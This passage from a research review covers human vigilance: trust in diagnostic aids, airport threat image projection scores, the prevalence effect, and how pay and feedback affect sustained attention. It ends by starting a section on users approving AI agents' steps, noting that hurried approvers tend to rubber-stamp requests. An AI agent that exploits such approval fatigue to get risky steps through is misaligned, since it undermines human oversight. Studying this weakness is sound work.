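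Students who caught the wrong diagnosis had checked 89% of the relevant readings for the first nine faults, compared with 49% for those who accepted it. But more checking would not have helped about a fifth of the students who accepted it, because they had already opened every reading they needed to prove it wrong. They may have looked at the readings without thinking about them, or given the aid's opinion more weight than the evidence.

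In an earlier experiment, Manzey, Bahner and Hüper (2006) tried the reverse. Bahner and colleagues report that students who experienced wrong diagnoses from the aid during training later verified its diagnoses more thoroughly than students who had only heard a warning. However, they did not check the system more than the other students while the aid was silent. This last result came from an exploratory analysis, so it is weaker evidence than the later experiment, which was designed to test the question.

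The experiments suggest that an operator has to learn separately that the aid can miss a fault and that it can misjudge one. Some evidence conflicts with this. Bahner and colleagues cite Muir and Moray (1996), who found that distrust of one function spread to others. Wickens and colleagues found that pilots whose alarm often went off falsely but rarely missed a fault looked at the gauges about twice as much as pilots with a perfect alarm. Until the conflict is resolved, including both kinds of failure in training would be safer than counting on one lesson to carry over.

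### The first failure

The warned students' error rate fell from 80% on the first missed fault in Bahner's test to 22% on the second, while the other group's stayed at 18%. The warned students seem to have learned about as much from a single failure during the test as the others had from two failures in training.

Outside the laboratory, the dangerous failure is often the first one an operator has seen in months or years. Nearly all laboratory research has trouble studying such failures because each participant can provide only one first failure. Experimenters tend to make the aid fail repeatedly to collect enough data, and participants learn to expect it. Suppose an experiment had ten failures, and participants missed the first 80% of the time and each later one 22% of the time. The average miss rate would be about 28%, far below the 80% for the first failure.

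Focusing on first failures leaves very little data. If eight out of ten people miss one, the true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 44% to 97%. A precise estimate would need many more participants, each completing a long session to provide a single observation.

Participants in these experiments had reason to expect failures, which affects each result differently. Wickens and colleagues told their pilots what mistakes to expect, so their results describe people who already distrust an alarm rather than people surprised by its mistakes. Participants in the 1993 flight simulation also had plenty of chances to learn that the routine missed malfunctions, yet those whose routine had constant reliability still detected its failures poorly. This is more worrying because a real operator would have less warning. In Bahner's test, the wrong diagnosis came right after a missed fault,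 when students had the most reason to be suspicious, and most of them accepted it anyway.

Bahner's students also took the test on the same day as the training. The experiment shows that experiencing a failure can make people more careful for an hour or two, but not whether the effect would last through months of using an aid that never failed. If it fades, employers would need to keep simulating failures during real work, where operators could mistake them for real ones.

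## Fictional threats on airport X-ray screens

Airport screeners search X-ray images of baggage for bombs, guns and knives, which passengers almost never carry. To give screeners something to find, many airports use threat image projection (TIP), software that inserts stored images of prohibited items into X-ray images of baggage during live screening. Unlike the false signals at Fort Bliss, a TIP image appears inside the bag, where a real threat would be, so a screener should have to search properly to find it.

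Airports use threat image projection (TIP) to show screeners threats more often, give them feedback, and measure their performance. It could succeed at one of these and fail at another. For example, TIP scores might accurately identify the best screeners even if TIP doesn't make anyone better.

### From the bag to the score

*Reliability and validity of threat image projection data* (Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, 2025) describes the procedure at a European airport. A screener logs in at the X-ray machine, usually for about 20 minutes. The threat image projection (TIP) software randomly selects 2.9% of bags at this airport, and between 1% and 4% at airports generally. It takes a fictional threat from a library of about 1,000 images, at least 600 of them bombs, and places it at a random position in the X-ray image of the bag. Screeners know that TIP is monitoring them, but not which images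 it has altered.

A screener who suspects a prohibited item presses a button and immediately learns whether the item was fictional. If it was, the screener must inspect the image again with the fictional item removed, since the bag could also contain a real threat. If it wasn't, staff search the bag by hand or test it for traces of explosives. When a screener fails to respond to a fictional threat in time, a message reports the miss (Hofer and Schwaninger, 2005, *Using Threat Image Projection Data for Assessing Individual Screener Performance*).

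Airports typically calculate each screener's hit rate over six months. At many European airports, screeners whose rate falls below a minimum must take remedial training and pass a test in interpreting X-ray images before returning to work (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022, *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*). Some airports also reward or penalise screeners for their scores.

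The scores leave out false alarms. Screeners also stop bags for large bottles of liquid or electronics that passengers should have taken out, so stopping a bag that contains no fictional threat is often correct.

### The prevalence effect

The argument for making threats less rare comes from the prevalence effect, which the vision researcher Jeremy Wolfe and his colleagues demonstrated in 2005. They asked people to look for tools among other objects. People missed 7% of the tools when half of the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* lists later studies that found the same effect when people searched mammograms and looked for road hazards.

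Wolfe's group then tested volunteers on X-ray images of luggage. The volunteers missed 20% of targets when half of the bags contained one, and 46% when 2% did. They were members of the public, and they looked only for guns and knives because untrained people find bombs too difficult to identify, according to Scientific American's *Why We Don't See Lions, Bombs and Breast Cancers*.

Training does not remove the effect. *Prevalence effects in newly trained airport checkpoint screeners* (Wolfe, Brunelli and colleagues, 2013) found that newly trained screeners also missed rare targets. According to Hopkin's *Baggage Screeners Detect Danger Better with More Danger to Detect*, banned objects were rare in the first three sets of images the screeners viewed, common in the fourth, and rare again in the last. Detection improved in the fourth set and stayed better in the last. This is more encouraging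 than the result at Fort Bliss, where practice with frequent signals did not significantly help trainees when signals became rare. But the fourth set came late in the session, so some of the improvement may have come from practice with the task.

When threats are rare, screeners seem to demand more evidence before reporting one. *Measuring and Maintaining Performance in X-ray Baggage Inspection at Security Checkpoints* (Buser, 2023) describes an experiment in which 71 professional screeners each completed two hour-long sessions, several weeks apart. In one session, half of the images contained a threat, and in the other, one in eight did. When threats were rarer, the screeners detected a smaller share of them but also raised fewer false alarms and spent less time on each image.

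The usual formula for d′ gave a higher sensitivity when threats were rare, even though the screeners searched faster. Buser attributes this to the formula's assumption that the evidence varies as much among threats as among harmless bags. In her data, when z(false-alarm rate) fell by one, z(hit rate) fell by only about 0.65. Since d′ is the difference between the two, it rises by about 0.35 when a screener merely becomes that much more reluctant to report a threat. She calculated the 0.65 by comparing the same two sessions, so she can't use it to prove that sensitivity stayed the same, but earlier studies of X-ray search had found a similar value.

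Caution may be only part of the explanation. Donnelly, Muhl-Richardson and colleagues (2019) report in *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats* that people look at fewer objects in each image when targets are rare. A screener who stops searching early will miss more threats and raise fewer false alarms, so their scores will look much like those of a screener who uses a stricter criterion.

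Buser told the screeners how often to expect threats, but the prevalence effect took the first 20 minutes to develop fully, as they saw how often threats appeared. Reminding screeners that a bomb could appear at any time is therefore unlikely to work as well as showing them a fictional one.

### Does TIP improve detection?

TIP makes threats more frequent, but an airport that inserts fictional threats into 1% to 4% of bags only reaches about the frequency that Wolfe's experiments treated as rare. His volunteers missed 30% of targets when targets appeared in 1% of images, and 46% when they appeared in 2% of bags.

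This could still be a large improvement over almost never. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* reports on players of a baggage-screening game who searched for 78 illegal items. They spotted 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. If the rare items were not also harder to see, much of the benefit may come from raising prevalence to about 1%.

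The players seemed to adjust to how often each particular item appeared, which may limit how much TIP helps. At the airport in Buser and colleagues' study, each library showed about 250 items from four angles. If the software used every item equally often, any one item would appear in roughly one bag in 8,600. Bombs as a group would appear in nearly 2% of bags. TIP may therefore help a good deal if screeners learn to expect bombs in general, but much less if they learn to expect particular devices.

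Laboratory attempts to counter the prevalence effect have mostly failed. Wolfe's group tried seven remedies, according to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*. Forcing people to respond more slowly did not help, and neither did having two people search together. Adding common targets did not improve detection of the rare ones, which is discouraging for TIP. The only remedy that worked was to insert bursts of frequent targets, with feedback, between long stretches of rare targets without feedback. These bursts also increased false alarms, so people may have become more willing to report a target rather than better at detecting one.

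TIP also gives feedback, but it shows its images only occasionally through the day. A burst of frequent threats is more like a short training session before a shift, which airports could provide without altering the X-ray image of any passenger's bag.

Medical researchers have also considered planting artificial cases among real ones. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* reports that inserting such cases did not improve sensitivity over double screening. Artificial cases may still be useful, since double screening is itself a safeguard, but the result suggests that an employer should compare TIP with paying for a second observer as well as with doing nothing.

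TIP doesn't quite test Bainbridge's warning about trust, since a fictional bomb in a bag is not a mistake by the X-ray machine. It may create a different problem, because a screener who has only seen fictional bombs could come to expect the next one to be fictional too. Buser and colleagues cite a concern that such screeners may assume a bag is safe once the software shows that it contains no fictional threat. The procedure then requires a further inspection, but a screener who expects to find nothing may not search well.

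A direct test of TIP would compare how many real items screeners found at similar checkpoints with different insertion rates, including zero. The data from Buser and colleagues cannot show whether TIP improves detection of real items, because every screener worked with TIP throughout. TIP hit rates rose over the four years, but screeners might have become better at finding bombs or merely more familiar with the images.

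### How many images make a fair score

TIP has better evidence behind it as a way of measuring people. Buser and colleagues analysed 1,199,838 responses to fictional threats by 728 screeners between July 2015 and June 2019. They measured the reliability of the scores, which is the share of the variation in scores that reflects real differences between people. They randomly divided each screener's responses into two halves, calculated a hit rate for each half, and checked how strongly the two rates were correlated across all screeners. If the scores were pure luck, the two rates would not be correlated.

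Reliability depends on how many images each person has seen. The Spearman–Brown formula predicts how much it improves when a test becomes longer:

r₂ = k r₁ / (1 + (k − 1) r₁)

Here r₁ is the reliability of the original test, and r₂ is the reliability of a test k times as long. In the first six months, 93 images per screener gave a reliability of 0.7. To find how many would give 0.9, rearrange the formula:

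k = r₂(1 − r₁) / (r₁(1 − r₂)) = (0.9 × 0.3) / (0.7 × 0.1) ≈ 3.86

The test would have to be 3.86 times as long, or about 359 images. Buser and colleagues give 357, and the difference is probably due to rounding. The formula's predictions closely matched the reliabilities they observed, even though it was derived for standardised tests and TIP shows everybody different images of varying difficulty.

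A reliability of 0.7 is enough for a first impression, or for dividing screeners into groups to try out new equipment. If a low score has consequences for the individual, Buser and colleagues recommend at least 0.8 and ideally more than 0.9. By that standard, many screeners had not seen enough images for an airport to send them to remedial training based on a six-month score, and the problem grew worse over the four years.

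| Reliability | Images needed, first half-year | Screeners with too few | Images needed, last half-year | Screeners with too few |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 93 | 16% | 189 | 53% |
| 0.8 | 159 | 25% | 324 | 82% |
| 0.9 | 357 | 52% | 728 | 100% |

The scores became less reliable because the screeners did better. As more of them approached a perfect score, the differences between them shrank and became harder to detect. Suppose screeners' true hit rates average 85%, with a standard deviation of 5.5 percentage points. Over 100 images, luck adds an error of about 3.6 points. Reliability is the true variance divided by the total variance, or 5.5² / (5.5² + 3.6²), which is 0.70. Now suppose the average rises to 93% and the standard deviation of the true rates falls to 3 points. Each person's score is more precise, because luck adds only about 2.6 points, but reliability falls to 3² / (3² + 2.6²),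 or 0.57.

Hofer and Schwaninger had run into much the same problem in 2005. They found acceptable reliability for screeners of checked baggage but no more than 0.58 for screeners of cabin baggage, whose hit rates were already high.

Buser and colleagues suggest that hit rates may have risen through experience, training, better selection of staff, or familiarity with the images. A rough calculation suggests that screeners had few chances to become familiar with the images. The average screener saw 345 fictional threats every six months, or about 2,760 over four years. The airport's two libraries together held about 2,000 images, so a screener would have seen a typical image only once or twice. But the same bomb also appeared from other angles, and the missed-image messages may have helped screeners remember it.

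As a remedy, they propose replacing the easiest images once the average hit rate approaches 90%. This would help an airport compare its screeners, but it would also lower everyone's score. If the airport kept the same pass mark, it would send more screeners to remedial training unnecessarily.

### Real items in covert tests

TIP scores can be reliable without reflecting the ability to find real threats, so Buser and colleagues compared them with results from covert tests, in which an auditor tries to carry a real prohibited item or a harmless replica past screeners who have not been warned. They used only tests in which the item was in cabin baggage, and screeners found it 79% of the time.

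Screeners with higher TIP hit rates were more likely to find the item. The odds of finding it rose by a factor of 1.463 for each increase of one standard deviation in hit rate. (The text gives 1.481, but 1.463 agrees with the coefficient in the results table.) Given the average of 79%, a screener one standard deviation above average would find about 85% of the items, and one a standard deviation below average would find about 72%.

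This evidence is useful because earlier results were mixed. Mitroff and colleagues (2017) found a modest correlation of 0.31 between TIP and covert tests in one dataset and none in another. The new study has inconsistent figures, with the number of tests given as 1,184 or 1,194 and the number of screeners as 468 or 474. Its breakdown by type of item adds up to 1,483, with no explanation for this larger discrepancy.

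The link also doesn't show that high scorers are better at telling threats from harmless items, because they may just stop more bags, and neither test counts false alarms. The TIP scores didn't strictly predict the covert test results, because they included images from the six months after each covert test as well as the six months before. The airport discussed each test with the screeners involved, so failing one could have affected how carefully they worked afterwards.

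Detection depended more on how well the auditor hid the item than on which screener was looking. According to the statistical model, a screener with an average TIP score had roughly an 82% chance of finding a gun in the simplest tests and a 35% chance in the most complex. The gap may be somewhat exaggerated, because staff reviewed the difficulty of each test after they knew the result and may have been inclined to rate a missed item as hard to find.

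Covert tests also cover hand searches and pat-downs, which TIP cannot, and they remind screeners that not every threat is fictional. But this airport conducted an average of only about two and a half relevant tests per screener in four years, far too few to judge an individual, whereas TIP provided hundreds of images.

### Unrealistic images

Screeners found a larger share of fictional threats than of real ones in the covert tests, perhaps partly because some TIP images are too easy. The software places threats at random, so a bomb can pass through the solid heel of a shoe, or a gun can lie on top of a purse too small to hide it. Riz à Porta and colleagues asked 51 professional screeners to rate 600 TIP images from a European airport. The screeners judged 34% of them unrealistic, either because the threat looked artificial or because no terrorist would have put it there. The share was 65%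 for threats placed among loose items in a tray and 8% for threats placed in a bag.

If screeners learn to spot these flaws, TIP could train them to look for the wrong thing. *Evaluating Artifact Effects in Threat Image Projection for X-Ray Baggage Screening* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2025) tested this by showing the same images to 83 other screeners, sometimes with the threat and sometimes without it. Threats that passed through other objects were no easier to find. This makes sense, because a screener has to notice the threat before noticing its impossible position. Threats at an odd angle to everything around them were easier to find, probably because they catch the eye.

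The effect was small. About one image in six had a badly aligned threat, and correcting all of them would raise the airport's miss rate from 11.7% to 12.8%, according to the model's estimate. Screeners there found 88% of fictional threats, so they could not have been relying mainly on a flaw that most of the images lacked.

Placing threats in simple bags probably inflates the scores more. When Riz à Porta and colleagues excluded images of simple baggage, the detection rate was about ten percentage points lower. That would bring 88% down to about 78%, close to the 79% in Buser and colleagues' covert tests, although the match may be a coincidence. An airport can therefore use TIP to compare screeners with each other, but it shouldn't assume that screeners who score 90% will catch 90% of real bombs.

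Airports could make TIP more realistic by placing more of the threats in cluttered bags. They would still need to put some in trays of loose items, or screeners might learn to ignore the trays.

### The 20-minute limit

TIP also lets researchers study how long screeners can work before they start to miss threats. The EU allows them to inspect X-ray images for only 20 minutes before they take a ten-minute break or move to another job at the checkpoint. Buser suspects that regulators took the limit from laboratory research on the vigilance decrement. Some airports would like longer sessions, especially where screeners work in a separate room and lose time walking to and from it.

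In Buser's experiment with 71 screeners, one group took a ten-minute break every 20 minutes and the other worked for an hour without stopping. Neither group got worse at telling threats from harmless bags. The breaks made no difference to detection, but screeners without them reported more distress.

This is quite unlike Fort Bliss, where rest breaks gave some of the clearest benefits. One likely reason is that a lamp failure lasted only a moment, so a trainee who looked away missed it. A bag stays on the screen until the screener makes a decision, so a brief lapse may only delay that decision slightly. But threats were also far more common in the experiment than at an airport, appearing in at least one of every eight images, which could have helped hold the screeners' attention.

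Buser then tested longer sessions at a real airport for four months. Twenty-two screeners worked in a room away from the checkpoint for up to an hour at a time, and could stop earlier if they felt tired. They completed 1,170 sessions and saw more than 6,000 fictional threats. Overall, their hit rate did not decline significantly with time. As a session went on, they made decisions slightly faster and sent fewer bags for a hand search, which suggests that they became less willing to report a threat.

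Buser's thesis describes a decline in the hit rate when screeners had to inspect many images per minute. However, the relevant coefficient is printed with a positive sign, which would mean the opposite, so this result needs checking. A decline would agree with an earlier field study by Meuter and Lacherez (2016), in which the hit rate fell by two percentage points during sessions of up to 30 minutes, but only when screeners inspected more than 5.4 images a minute.

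Buser suggests that airports could consider sessions of 30 to 40 minutes. The screeners stopped after about 35 minutes on average, and said it became difficult to continue after 30 to 40 minutes. Since they could leave when they felt tired, the results are better evidence for letting screeners choose to work longer than for requiring it. Session length may also matter less than who is working. Time, workload, the time of day and the stage of the study together explained 1.8% of the variation in detecting fictional threats, while differences between screeners explained 9.9%.

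## What pay does to sustained attention

At Fort Bliss, a small payment for each signal improved detection only briefly. A more generous or better designed scheme might have worked for longer. But whether money can sustain attention depends on why attention fades, and psychologists still disagree about that.

### Boredom, depletion or better things to think about

The simplest explanation for declining attention is understimulation, which psychologists also call the mindlessness theory. A monotonous task stops engaging people, so their minds wander. If so, pay should improve performance by giving people a reason to care about the task.

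According to depletion theories, attention draws on a limited supply that only rest can restore. In *Periodic performance feedback and cognitive ability interactively mitigate the vigilance decrement*, Robison, Flores and Rudd (2026) allow that a reward could improve performance throughout a session, because people might devote more of the supply to the task, but it shouldn't slow the decline in performance over the session. Esterman and colleagues suggest that a reward might even speed up the decline, since people who try harder could use up the supply faster.

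The opportunity cost theory, which Kurzban and colleagues proposed in 2013, holds that attention declines because people turn to other things, not because a mental resource runs out. Watching a display closely means giving up something else, such as daydreaming or planning the weekend. As the session goes on, those alternatives come to seem more valuable than the display, and people shift some of their attention to them. Pay should reduce the decline if it stays large enough to compete with the alternatives until the end. A flat fee may not, because people should withdraw effort as a session continues for the same reward. *Feeling the force* also draws this prediction from the theory.

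| Explanation | Overall performance with pay | Decline over time with pay |
|---|---|---|
| Understimulation | Better | Smaller, if the money keeps people engaged |
| Depletion | Possibly better | No smaller, perhaps larger |
| Opportunity cost | Better | Smaller, if the stakes stay high enough |

Better overall performance is therefore compatible with all three theories. A smaller decline is more informative, because depletion theories can't easily explain it unless people have rested.

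Some evidence suggests that people still have attention available after a long session. Esterman and colleagues describe a 2015 experiment in which Hopstaken and colleagues kept people at a task for two hours. Performance and pupil responses to what people saw both declined, then recovered when the experimenters offered a reward. *Dissociable Effects of Reward on P300 and EEG Spectra* reports a similar result from a long visual task, in which money improved accuracy and speed only when vigilance was low. These findings weigh against depletion theories but don't refute them, since people might hold some attention in reserve and use it when offered a reward.

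The theories may also each be partly right. Lupiáñez, Luna and Smilek (2026) conclude in *Advances in vigilance research* that no single theory fully accounts for the vigilance decrement, which probably has several interacting causes.

### Eighteen dollars, lost slowly or all at once

In 2014, Esterman's group compared people who received no reward with people who could earn money or a shorter session by doing well. The rewards made people more accurate and more consistent, but performance declined at much the same rate with or without them. This seems to support depletion, but it also fits the opportunity cost theory, because the amount people could still win shrank as the session went on.

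The 2016 experiments separated these explanations by keeping the full amount at stake until near the end. Participants watched photographs of cities and mountains that faded into one another every 0.8 seconds. They pressed a button for each city and did nothing for a mountain, which was one photograph in ten. Everyone started with $18 to lose, under one of two schemes:

- With small losses, a participant lost 25 cents for each mountain at which he or she pressed the button, over a ten-minute session.
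- With a single large loss, a participant lost all $18 for pressing the button at one particular mountain, which had a green outline. The experimenters said that it would appear at random, but it always appeared after ten minutes of a 12-minute session.

Both schemes raised overall accuracy above that of the unpaid group from 2014. Esterman and colleagues tested for a decline in accuracy by measuring the change in sensitivity (d′) per minute over the first ten minutes. Each experiment's analysis included 17 or 18 participants, who each completed two sessions.

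| Experiment | First session | Change in d′ per minute | Second session | Change in d′ per minute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1a | Small losses | −0.08 | Large loss | −0.01 |
| 1b | Large loss | −0.105 | Small losses | −0.07 |
| 2 | No money | −0.105 | Large loss | −0.003 |
| 3 | Large loss | −0.033 | Large loss | +0.017 |

The large loss prevented the decline in all three experiments where people faced it in their second session. Practice alone doesn't explain this, because performance still declined at about the usual rate when people faced small losses in their second session.

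When the large loss came first, participants' performance declined steeply in Experiment 1b but not significantly in Experiment 3. The estimate from Experiment 3 is too imprecise to rule out an ordinary decline, and the average change across both groups is about −0.07 a minute, roughly the same as with small losses. These data give little reason to think that the prospect of a large loss helps people who are new to a task.

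Esterman and colleagues suggest that an unfamiliar task may make extra demands that deplete attention, whatever the stakes. Alternatively, experienced participants may have had a better idea of when the large loss would come. Suppose a participant knows that the session lasts 12 minutes and thinks the green-outlined mountain is equally likely to appear in any of them. In the first minute, the chance is 1 in 12, so an average of $1.50 is at stake. If the mountain hasn't appeared after nine minutes, the chance of it appearing in the next minute is 1 in 3, and the average at stake is $6. With small losses, about $1.80 is at stake in every minute.

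On this view, the large loss raised the stakes as the session went on, at least for people who could judge how long they had left, and newcomers would have been worse at judging that. Participants who faced the large loss twice became more consistent in their response times during the second session, perhaps because they remembered when the mountain had appeared in the first. This explanation is speculative, since the experiments didn't measure what people expected.

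The scheme could also have gone wrong if participants had watched only for the green outline, since only the mountain with that outline cost them money. Their accuracy on ordinary mountains suggests that they didn't, perhaps because the photographs changed too quickly for that to be safe.

Esterman and colleagues suggest that an unpredictable high reward might help baggage screeners, radiologists and passport officers. An employer could imitate it with one high-stakes test at an unannounced time in each shift. But the incentive would disappear after the test unless employees believed that another might follow. The cost could also be a problem, since $18 for 12 minutes is $90 an hour.

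These experiments differ greatly from most monitoring jobs. Participants pressed a button for nine photographs out of ten, whereas a typical operator does nothing for long periods. The ten-minute task was also short, although Esterman and colleagues cite a 1962 experiment on reward and feedback, by Sipowicz, Ware and Baker, in which people sustained their attention for over two hours.

### Earning an early finish

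Time off might be a cheaper reward than money. *Piece-Rate Time-Based Incentives Improve Sustained Attention* (Garner, Shuman and Robison, 2024) reports two experiments in which some participants were told that the length of the session would depend partly on how well they did. Everyone's reactions slowed during the session, but those who could shorten it slowed less. They also reported steadier motivation and alertness.

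*Inattention over time-on-task* (Drody, Pereira and colleagues, 2025) examines what people do when they have something more interesting to watch than their task. It reanalyses an experiment in which 166 students spent 20 minutes pressing a key whenever a letter matched the one before it. The students could turn on a video of a talk about magic at any point. The experimenters told half of them that they could leave early if they did well enough on the letters, and that watching the video would not count against them.

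The median student with ordinary instructions had the video on for about 212 of the 468 letters, compared with 15 for students who hoped to leave early. Those hoping to leave early also increased their viewing more slowly over the session, and their performance on the letters declined less. This fits the opportunity cost theory well, because the students had a visible alternative and chose it less often when the main task was worth more to them. An employer couldn't copy the scheme exactly, because the promise of leaving early was false and everybody stopped after the same 20 minutes.

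Other attempts have been less successful. In the 2014 experiment by Esterman's group, the chance of a shorter session didn't reduce the decline. In *Regulating Mind-Wandering and Sustained Attention with Goal-Setting, Feedback, and Incentives*, Robison (2018) gave people about half an hour of a simple reaction task, pressing a key as soon as a stopwatch on the screen started. Neither money nor the chance to leave early improved their performance, although people who could leave early reported more motivation and less mind-wandering.

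It is unclear why early release worked for Garner and colleagues but not for Robison and colleagues. Garner and colleagues paid a piece rate, which may have made each response seem more worthwhile. Performance-based rewards also improved vigilance in an experiment by Robison and Nguyen (2023), one of several such results that Robison and colleagues cite. On balance, the evidence favours some benefit, but its size is much less certain.

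Robison also suggests that rewards may work partly because they give people a definite goal. In another of his experiments, a difficult goal improved sustained attention compared with no specific goal, even without a reward. If he is right, an employer might get some of the benefit of a bonus by setting a demanding target without paying extra.

### Scores, stars and important moments

People in a pay scheme usually learn how well they are doing, and that feedback might help even without the money. Robison and colleagues tested this by asking students to spot zeros among forward and backward Ds, which flashed for 0.04 seconds. During a ten-second pause after every 90 characters, some students saw their accuracy and others saw only a countdown.

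In the first experiment, with 595 students and a nine-minute task, d′ fell by 0.17 per block of 90 characters without feedback and by 0.03 with it. Part of that difference came from a jump in accuracy after the first score appeared. In the second experiment, with 99 students and a task twice as long, the decline was again smaller with feedback. But in the third, with 281 students at another university, feedback made no difference. Those students were more accurate overall, so they may have needed it less.

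At Fort Bliss, feedback had no significant effect either. Still, the two positive experiments are a problem for depletion theories, because both groups had the same pauses and only one could see its scores. They also make pay schemes harder to interpret, because if a bonus comes with a weekly score, the score may account for some of the improvement.

Rewards may improve attention even when they don't depend on it. In *Rewards Transiently and Automatically Enhance Sustained Attention*, Trach, deBettencourt and colleagues (2025) had people report the colour of a pair of shapes, which was the same nine times out of ten. Every 20 seconds or so, the shapes turned black and participants guessed which one would bring a reward. A good guess earned two yellow stars and a bad one earned two red crosses, neither of which was worth any money in the first experiment.

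In two experiments with 161 participants, Trach and colleagues found that people were more vigilant on a colour task for a few seconds after receiving a reward. A third experiment, with 135 participants, found the same effect when people received rewards without having to make a choice. The researchers attribute it to a general boost in arousal or motivation, but the comparison was with people who had just seen that they had won nothing, so disappointment could account for some of the difference. An effect this brief is also of little use to an employer who pays a bonus every six months.

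Attention may depend on a task's importance as well as its reward. *A Structural Model of Attentional Effort Dynamics* (2025), in the journal Human Factors, describes a statistical model of how baseball umpires adjust their attention to the state of the game. The model treats attention as a choice that depends on how much people think is at stake. According to Texas A&M Engineering's *Why focus changes when it matters most* (2026), the researchers compared thousands of ball and strike calls with ball-tracking data. Umpires' calls were biased when the pitcher had high status, but the bias almost vanished when the model classified the umpires as highly attentive.

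The model's only measure of attention is inferred from the same decisions it is meant to explain. The researchers suggest that targeted incentives could improve such decisions, but the study doesn't test this because the umpires' pay didn't vary. If the model is right, it is discouraging for monitoring jobs in which the critical moment looks like any other, because a screener can't tell that the next bag contains a bomb the way an umpire can tell that a game is close.

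### Bonuses for airport screeners

Airports are among the few workplaces that test attention often enough to base pay on it. Some reward or penalise screeners for their hit rates on threat image projection (TIP), according to Bassetti (2017) and Di Cato (2021), both cited by Buser and colleagues. Buser and colleagues' own data come from a single airport, so they can't show whether screeners who work for a bonus find more threats than those who don't. The US Transportation Security Administration, which screens passengers at most American airports, also used to have a pay-for-performance system.

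The existence of these schemes doesn't show that they improve detection. To find out, an airport would have to introduce a bonus at only some checkpoints, then compare all of them on covert tests. TIP scores would be less convincing, because a bonus based on them gives screeners a reason to get better at TIP in particular, for example by memorising the images.

A bonus based on a six-month hit rate is also very different from the $18 that Esterman's participants could lose at any moment. At the airport that Buser and colleagues studied, detecting one more fictional threat in six months would raise a typical score by only 0.3 percentage points. If the bonus depends on reaching a pass mark, many screeners may have even less reason to try after four months, because some will be safely above the mark and others too far below to catch up.

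### Paying for hits, speed or luck

A poorly designed bonus could do harm even if it motivates people. TIP scores leave out false alarms, so a screener can raise their score by stopping more bags. The size of this problem depends on the consequences a screener faces for a false alarm.

Suppose an operator earns $1 for each hit and pays a penalty for each false alarm. If p is the chance that an item is a real event, reporting it is profitable whenever

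p × $1 > (1 − p) × penalty

The operator should report anything with more than about a 5% chance of being real if the penalty is 5 cents, and everything if there is no penalty. The table applies this rule to 10,000 items, of which 100 are real events, and to an operator with a d′ of 2.17, as in the example near the beginning of the report.

| Penalty for a false alarm | Hits out of 100 | False alarms out of 9,900 |
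|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 9,900 |
| 1 cent | 86 | about 1,390 |
| 5 cents | 64 | about 340 |
| 20 cents | 39 | about 70 |

The operator can tell threats from harmless bags equally well in every row. If the penalty for false alarms is too small, the queue fills with harmless bags, and if it is too large, the operator misses most of the threats. Real operators don't calculate so precisely, and a supervisor would soon step in if a screener stopped every bag.

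To deduct pay for false alarms, an employer has to know which items are harmless. Buser and colleagues mention a version of TIP for checked baggage that shows stored images of whole bags. These can include bags known to be harmless, so this version can measure false alarms too. Esterman and colleagues faced a similar problem, because participants could have avoided pressing at mountains by never pressing at all. The researchers therefore also deducted 25 cents if a participant had failed to press for the city just before a mountain.

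Paying for speed also gives reviewers a reason to approve a machine's recommendations without checking them properly. For example, a reviewer who earns 10 cents per recommendation might need five seconds to approve one and 30 to check it properly. In the extra 25 seconds, he could approve five more and earn another 50 cents.

If one recommendation in 100 is wrong and a check always reveals the mistake, a reviewer would gain from checking only if the fine for approving a wrong one exceeded $50. If the employer discovers only one wrong approval in ten, the fine would have to exceed $500. Letting reviewers go home once they have cleared the queue would have much the same effect as paying them by the item.

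People seem to trade speed against accuracy. Robison and colleagues cite an experiment by Mensen and colleagues that used feedback to emphasise one or the other in a task where people usually had to respond. The feedback could change speed or accuracy, but not both.

A bonus based on too few tests mostly rewards luck and gives people less reason to try. Suppose screeners receive a bonus for detecting at least 90% of test images, and one screener can raise her true hit rate from 85% to 92% by concentrating harder.

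| Number of test images | Chance of a bonus at 85% | Chance of a bonus at 92% |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 40% | 79% |
| 200 | 3% | 88% |

With 20 images, a screener has a good chance of earning a bonus without extra effort, and a one-in-five chance of missing it even with that effort. With 200, whether she earns it depends almost entirely on her effort. Covert tests would be a particularly poor basis for individual bonuses because each screener faces so few of them.

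### When the bonus ends

Performance may also drop when employers stop paying, though the slump among Fort Bliss trainees after their pay ended is only weak evidence of this. Experiment 1b by Esterman and colleagues is a mild counterexample. Participants went from risking one large loss to risking a series of small ones, and they still did better than the unpaid group. But they had $18 at stake both times, so this only shows that changing the form of a reward doesn't necessarily hurt performance.

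Feedback may be easier to withdraw than pay. Robison and colleagues list several experiments in which people who had received feedback kept doing better after it stopped. In one, soldiers trained with feedback to spot improvised bombs outperformed others on a later test without it, although their performance still declined during the test.

A bonus could do more lasting harm by weakening intrinsic motivation, the willingness to do a job for its own sake. People used to working for the bonus might then try less hard without it than if they had never received one. The Fort Bliss result fits this account, but the trainees may simply have been disappointed. Weakening intrinsic motivation could matter because Robison reports that people's own motivation is among the strongest predictors of how well they sustain attention.

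The experiments on early release seem to show the opposite. In Garner and colleagues' study, participants with an incentive reported steadier motivation, and in a second study by Drody and colleagues, motivation fell more gradually among those given motivating instructions. But participants rated their motivation during the task, and a loss of intrinsic motivation would appear after the reward had gone. The laboratory tasks were also dull, and participants probably had little interest in them to begin with. A screener who believes the job protects passengers may have more intrinsic motivation to lose.

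## People reviewing the actions of AI agents

An AI agent is a program, usually built on a language model, that carries out a task in many steps with little further instruction. It can read files, run commands and send messages. Many agents stop and ask the user for permission before taking a step that could do damage.

An agent's request for approval is often a single line, such as a command to run. To judge it, the user has to know what the agent has already done, what it plans to do next and what the step might break. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) adds that approvers are usually trying to get their own work done at the same time. *Platform Environment and Cognitive Load as a Cognitive Vulnerability* (Conklin, Gao and North, 2026) describes a similar problem in cyber defence, where an AI system's explanations of suspicious activity arrive faster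 than anyone can read them.

If the agent waits for an answer, careful checking delays the user's own work. This gives users a reason to hurry, much like reviewers who are paid per item.

### Approval fatigue

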